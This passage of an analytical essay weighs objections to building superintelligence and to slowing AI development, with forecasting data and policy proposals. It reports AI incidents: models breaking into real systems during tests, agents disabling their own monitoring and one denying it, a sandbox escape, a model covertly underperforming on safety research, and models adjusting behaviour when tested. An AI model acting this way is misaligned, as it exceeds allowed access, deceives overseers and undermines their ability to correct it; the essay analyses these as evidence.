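Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

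In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI thought the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. In September the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

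These incidents fit step 3 of the argument well, since capable agents treated barriers as things to get past. They are much weaker evidence for step 4. The Claude models were carrying out a task people had given them, and nothing in Anthropic's findings suggests that they sought power for its own sake. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, give a more alarming account, in which swarms of OpenAI's agents coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. They have an interest in defending their book's argument, but the companies also have reason to downplay such incidents.

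The incidents also partly support the developers' approach, because people noticed the failures, survived them and could study them. But tests are becoming less informative. According to Gibbs, Christiano said that AI systems can tell when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour accordingly.

Christiano hopes that AI systems will themselves work out how to control superintelligence. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence against the view that AI can't help with its own safety. But each failure came with a way of measuring it, much as a proof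 checker checks whether a model's proof is right.

AI is worse at judging research without such a measure. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose one from each pair of safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the researchers estimated 77 per cent for humans.

The AI also might not do its best. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on coding tasks the testers described as safety research, and about 16 per cent on matched tasks they described as improving capabilities. The model did not say it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the work, some of which were reasonable. Even so, anyone who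 relies on AI to solve the control problem already needs a good deal of control over that AI.

### Objections that would survive perfect control

Even if researchers solve all of this, so that *q* is 1 and every AI system does what its user intends, superintelligence could still be a bad idea if *W* is negative.

*Misuse* is the simplest case. *ASI will likely be misaligned* defines it as a person intending something evil and that evil thing then happening, which means the system has worked perfectly. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that by March 2026 Anthropic had found nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses, and Anthropic started a project to help them do so. Whether attackers or defenders gain more depends largely on who gets access first and how quickly defenders can make repairs.

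*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. Leaders who want to overthrow a government have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and those people can stop a coup if enough of them refuse. AI systems that did their jobs would remove that check. The routes the paper describes include a head of state replacing staff with AI loyal to him alone, a developer building a hidden loyalty into systems that it sells to the army, and a few people keeping the most capable models to themselves.

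Better control does not remove this danger, because the plotters need an AI that obeys them. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, outsiders could inspect them for hidden loyalties, and several institutions could share access to the most capable ones. These safeguards all depend on someone being able to check what the developers have done.

Precautions against one danger can make another worse. MIRI wants advanced AI work confined to a limited number of monitored and secured locations, which would make a runaway system less likely but give great power to whoever runs those locations. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI says it does not want to see power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". But if many people have very capable AI, more people can misuse it.

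*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), argues that people as a whole could lose their influence without anyone plotting it, even if each AI system did what its owner asked and each decision looked sensible to the person who made it. On its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff loses to one that doesn't, and a government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters.

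Voters might see this coming and use the influence they still have to tax AI companies or share out ownership. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the losses reinforce one another, because economic power brings political influence and shapes what people read and believe. Voters would have to act fairly early, while most of the benefits were arriving and the harm was hard to see.

If advanced AI worked, people would notice job losses first. Job loss is strictly an objection to AI's desirability, since a machine that did a job badly would not threaten anyone's livelihood for long. Some developers share the worry about where automation leads. In June 2026 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous", according to *Sam Altman Said Automating Everything Will Be 'Dangerous'* (2026).

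### Which objections changed

By late 2026 progress in AI had affected these objections in different ways.

| Objection | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People would lose control of superintelligence | Somewhat stronger and much more urgent | Agents got past real barriers, and superintelligence looks closer |
| AI cannot help to make AI safe | Weaker | Agents beat researchers' ideas on failures that people could measure |
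| Criminals or hostile states will misuse AI | Stronger | Models now have the hacking ability that critics had predicted |
| A small group will use AI to seize power | More urgent | The systems are more capable, but the argument is the same as in 2025 |
| People will gradually lose their influence | More urgent | AI can do more of the work, but there is little sign yet of governments needing people less |
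| AI will soon put large numbers out of work | Weaker for the near term | There were no large effects on employment by October 2026 |

The verdict on control is the most open to dispute. Anyone who believed Kwon in 2024 should have changed their mind a good deal after the incidents, but people who already expected agents to behave recklessly learned little from them.

### Two texts that set conditions

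In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The requirement for scientific consensus concerns *q*, and the requirement for public support covers everything else, because voters could still refuse a controllable superintelligence that they expected to take their work or entrench their rulers. The signers therefore avoided the mistake that Galbraith saw in opponents of missile defence, who asked only for proof that the system worked. But they did not say how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. And if no test can show how a superintelligence would behave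 when it had a real chance to seize power, scientists might be unable to reach a consensus honestly. Some signers would be content with a permanent ban, but others may have expected the condition to be met one day.

Altman and Brockman's proposal would let development continue unless it reaches a limit, whereas the *Statement* would stop it unless both conditions hold. Even so, they wrote in November 2026 that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They had sounded less conditional a few years earlier, when they and Ilya Sutskever justified building it despite the risks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported.

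Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the two men's reason for a limit, which is that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Such a system would do what people intended, but people could not follow its reasoning well enough to correct it. The two men therefore expect control to get harder as the gap in ability between AI and people widens, and they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

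Limiting the capability of AI models requires a way to measure it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is precise, but a useful capability level also has to indicate what a system could do, and nobody knows at what perplexity a model becomes able to deceive its monitors. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

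OpenAI's idea for the first threshold is more useful because it concerns control directly. According to Constantin, the threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That threshold may be close. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

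The proposal does not include a figure for the first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes, commenting on OpenAI's post, called it a fancy "way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if the laboratories fill in the details, but until they do, the rules are too incomplete for anyone to break. Even a well-enforced limit on how far AI may exceed people would do little to prevent a coup, since it would not restrict how many obedient systems one group could run.

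## How to separate the two objections in practice

On the day that Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan to slow AI development by law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Berkeley's petitioners had paired the same two objections in 1985, but to argue against building something rather than against a halt.

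He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. The second and third concern only whether a pause would be good. The first is harder to classify. If every country paused, no authoritarian state would get ahead, so the worry must be about a pause that only some countries observe. None of the three is a reason to think governments could not arrange a pause.

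### Six steps

The following steps work for a project or for a proposal to stop one.

1. Say what would count as success, as a capability level. "A missile shield" is too vague to judge, but "stops ten North Korean missiles with simple decoys" is not.
2. Give the chance of reaching that level if people seriously try, and a date. "Never" and "not by 2035" are different predictions.
3. Suppose the project has reached that level, and judge the result. Missed targets and broken promises have no place here.
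4. Judge a failed attempt separately, including how long people would take to notice that it had failed.
5. Say what evidence would make you drop each objection. A moral objection may not depend on evidence, but a prediction should.
6. Ask whether you would still object if your other claim were false.

Steps 2 to 4 supply *p*, *W* and *F* in the formula for an attempt's expected value. The last step is the quickest, and anyone can try it in conversation. Gabe Murphy in effect answered "no" when he said that a Golden Dome that guaranteed safety might be worth its astronomical cost, while Charles Glaser, who worried about perfect defences, would have answered "yes". A critic who can't answer probably hasn't decided which objection matters more.

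### What happened when forecasters tried something similar

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were experts who worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the median forecasts.

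| Question | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 of AI that outperforms people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains | 90 per cent | 88 per cent |
| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10 per cent | 25 per cent |
| The same, at the end | 0.12 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Chance that AI causes extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within 1,000 years | 30 per cent | 40 per cent |
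| Year when AI displaces people as the main force that decides the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups were almost equally confident that developers would build very capable AI this century. If we divide each group's median forecast for catastrophe by its median forecast for such AI, the sceptics gave such AI about a one in 750 chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, and the worried participants gave it between one in four and one in five. These figures are rough because they come from dividing medians. Arguing that powerful AI was coming would therefore not have won over these sceptics, because they already believed it.

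The two groups still disagreed about higher levels of capability. One of the main sources of disagreement was how long AI would take to become far better than people at everything relevant, which helps explain the 405 years between their dates in the last row. Step 1 matters because the groups give the same answer to "Will AI become very capable?" at one level of capability and very different answers at another.

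The participants barely changed their views after finding what they disagreed about. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so they had not misunderstood one another. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group will find that AI has developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer, which will be known in 2030, to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. That is an average over the possible answers, so a striking result could change people's views more.

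The two groups also wanted different evidence. The worried participants' best cruxes were mostly about research into making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that visibly sought power. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would change their minds. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics meant, though the agents were trying to raise their test score rather than gain power for its own sake.

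The twenty-two people were chosen because they disagreed strongly, so they are not a representative sample. However, a later analysis of a different group had a similar result. *Why They Disagree* (2025) used an automated method to analyze arguments that leading AI optimists and pessimists had made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that the two sides differed mainly over causes and predictions, not morals.

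On this evidence, separating the questions helps people find where they disagree but does little to resolve the disagreement. Finding it is still useful. Participants learned, for instance, that the much-debated near-term economic effects of AI would hardly change either group's forecast of catastrophe.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Breaking a forecast into parts can also make it worse. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2 per cent chance, which is roughly what six stages at about 50 per cent each produce. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* uses the forecast as a clear example of a mistake that can make almost anything look unlikely.

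The main error is to estimate the chance of passing each stage without assuming that the earlier ones were passed. A candidate who has survived the first three stages has shown that he is stronger than he looked, so his chance at the fourth should be higher. People also avoid high numbers because they have learned to fear overconfidence. By late March 2016 prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75 per cent. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that this estimate required about an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance at the convention, figures that many careful people would have hesitated to write down.

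A critic of a worldwide agreement to slow AI might say that Congress must approve it, the president must support it, China must sign, both countries must admit inspectors, the inspectors must catch cheats, governments must punish them, and the agreement must last. If each of these seven stages had a 60 per cent chance, the agreement would have a 3 per cent chance of success. But a Chinese government that had signed would be much more likely to admit inspectors than today's government seems to be. If each stage had an 85 per cent chance once the earlier ones had succeeded, the overall chance would be 32 per cent.

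Advocates of a slowdown can make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing many alternative routes to an event inflates its estimated probability if the estimate for each route is a little too high. Few people can tell a 3 per cent chance from a 10 per cent chance by intuition, but ten independent routes to an AI disaster make it 26 per cent likely at 3 per cent each and 65 per cent likely at 10 per cent each.

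The remedy is to use few stages, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones succeeded, and compare the product of these estimates with a direct guess at the overall probability. Step 3 also requires assuming that earlier steps succeeded. To judge a successful agreement with China, we have to imagine a world in which China agreed to it, and relations in that world are probably better than they are now.

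### Which slowdown?

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 signatures a few days later, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

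By December there were several proposals for using such means. Amodei's November plan calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside companies, and government power to block dangerous training or releases. It also includes a *waiting period*, during which a company may not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated what different waiting periods would achieve and described the policy he prefers.

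| Proposal | Who has to comply | Delay before AI can do all AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | Anthropic | About 2 weeks, if it continues throughout the period of fastest progress |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | American companies, by law | About 2 months |
| Pause, followed by an international agreement | China too | Many years, if the agreement holds |

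Lifland also estimated that delaying a single large training run by six weeks would gain only two or three days, because the company's other research would continue. This delay would achieve much less than the 14-day wait, even though it sounds like more. All these figures come from a model of how AI research speeds up, and Lifland calls those for the longer waiting period highly uncertain.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver ought to stop. This is a futility objection to the 14-day wait, and someone who makes it could still think a much longer slowdown would be excellent.

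### "It cannot be verified or enforced"

AI companies are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might prefer a slower race, but each gains by continuing while the others slow down. If they agreed to slow down, a company that cheated would gain most when all the others complied. Under the ABM Treaty, each superpower could use satellites to look for the other's launchers. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but the images don't show what the computers inside are doing.

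Amodei proposes putting evaluators from outside bodies such as METR inside each company, with roughly the access that employees have. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors work only because serious government penalties back them. This objection was good in September, when Anthropic was offering voluntary access, but it is weaker against the November plan, under which the law would require access and the government could block a model.

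None of this would reveal what Chinese companies were doing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, so he considers an international agreement probably necessary. Negotiators would have to decide what inspectors should check. Lifland's group prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, while Amodei would block models that reach certain capabilities without matching safety measures. A cap would probably be easier to check, because measuring computer use takes less judgement than deciding whether a model is dangerous. Lifland expects disputes over whether to block particular models, because the science of assessing their risks is still so poor.

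The feasibility objection is therefore weak against a waiting period at one company, moderate against an American law, and strong against a worldwide agreement signed next year. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and could pass a bill, though the White House may resist it.

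The objection rests partly on the limits of current monitoring tools, so better tools would weaken it. It also rests on the expectation that cheats will study the monitoring and adapt to it. A fair test would be for a company to break its own waiting period by prior arrangement, without telling the evaluators, to see whether they notice. If they kept missing it, advocates of this kind of monitoring ought to lose confidence in it.

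People's reactions to the July letter also help show which objection they hold. If someone objects to a slowdown only because nobody can verify it, they have good reason to want the verification tools that the letter's signers asked for. If they oppose the tools too, they are probably worried about what governments would do with them, just as opponents of geoengineering research worry that it will make deployment more likely.

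### "It would be bad if it succeeded"

If the monitoring works and every country complies, the strongest objection is that the slowdown would delay everything good that AI could do. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a great many people would die because of even a one-year delay. Whoever enforced the slowdown would also have considerable power over the most important technology in the world, and established companies might use the rules to keep out new rivals.

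But a year's delay could make it more likely that people keep control of superintelligence. Suppose we value superintelligence at +100 if people keep control and −1,000 if they lose it, and the delay itself at −5. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of control by more than about half a percentage point. Someone who values the loss of control at −100 would need an improvement of 2.5 points. The argument depends on whether researchers would use the year well.

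Amodei has changed his mind on that point as AI has improved. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying the dangers of such weak models was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so safety researchers have something to study, and he thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If safety research made no more progress during a slowdown than it would have anyway, that would be strong evidence against his view.

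"China would get ahead" is a serious objection, but it belongs with the harm from a failed attempt, because in a successful one China slows down too. If American companies stopped for two years and Chinese companies secretly continued, the United States could lose its lead to a government that had already broken its word. The size of the loss depends on how quickly the cheating is detected. If inspectors caught it within a month, American companies would have lost about a month. Better monitoring therefore makes success more likely and failure less harmful, much as Nitze's cost test made one fact about a missile defence relevant to both objections. Under Lifland's plan, if negotiations collapse, American companies would resume work, as slowly as they could without losing to China.

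### What David Sacks objects to

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, is one of the best-known critics of these plans. He objects to what the companies want from the government, and his case does not rest on whether the plans would work. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told the companies in September that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". In his view, they were asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to replace product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do, with an approval process. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that after the November plan he accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for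 its own benefit.

Sacks is right that a company can stop whenever it likes, and that executives who call their own product dangerous should explain why they keep building it. His argument is weaker on two points. A company that stops alone may only lose its lead to a rival, and Amodei says that some kinds of coordination between rivals are legally difficult without government support. Liability also does little to deter a company from risking a disaster too large for it to pay for. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal that companies should remain liable even when they comply with the new rules. This proposal answers the complaint about replacing liability but not the one about capture.

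Step 6 separates Sacks from Karpf, although both attacked Amodei's proposals that September. Karpf also thinks the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself, but his point about bank supervisors would lose its force if the government backed the evaluators with heavy penalties. The same penalties should worry Sacks more, because rules that nobody enforces can't protect established companies from competition.

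A worldwide pause that governments could verify would remove one of Amodei's objections to a pause, his worry about authoritarian states. He would probably still object, though with less reason, because the benefits of AI would still be lost and he believes careful companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

### When wanting something makes it possible

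The procedure treats the chance of success and the value of success as separate, but people put money and effort into what they want, which can make it more likely to succeed. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026, though endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out. Anyone who had said in August that these rivals would never agree to endorse one was predicting what their leaders would want, and the prediction failed without any technical advance.

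Karpf (2026) makes the point more broadly in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that any emerging technology "bends toward money" and that regulation changes which uses are profitable. If voters dislike a technology enough to elect people who restrict it, it may never reach the capability its developers promised.

It therefore helps to give two figures in step 2, one for the chance of success if people seriously try and one for the chance that they will try. A critic who combines them can make a prediction come true. If enough officials say that China will never agree to a slowdown, nobody will make China a serious offer, and the lack of an agreement will look like proof that they were right. Similarly, critics who oppose a project as harmful can persuade a legislature to cut the project's budget, and its failure will then look like proof that it could not work.

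Separating the objections can also divide a political coalition. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the coalition behind the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence as bipartisan, with more than 50,000 signatures. If organisers pressed every signer to say whether a controllable superintelligence would be acceptable, they might end up with two smaller campaigns.

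Opponents of the laboratories' plans have the same difficulty. In the left-leaning *New Republic*, Noah (*There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, 2026) opposes leaving the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI, as does Sacks. But Noah also calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation. Noah and Sacks could help defeat the same bill and then disagree completely about what should replace it.

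A coalition doesn't have to combine everyone's reasons, though. The scientists who signed the Pledge against SDI had to endorse all its claims, whether or not they were competent to judge each one. The July letter called more narrowly for tools for slowing down, so people who disagreed about a pause could sign it. Amodei signed, although he thinks a pause would be a mistake.
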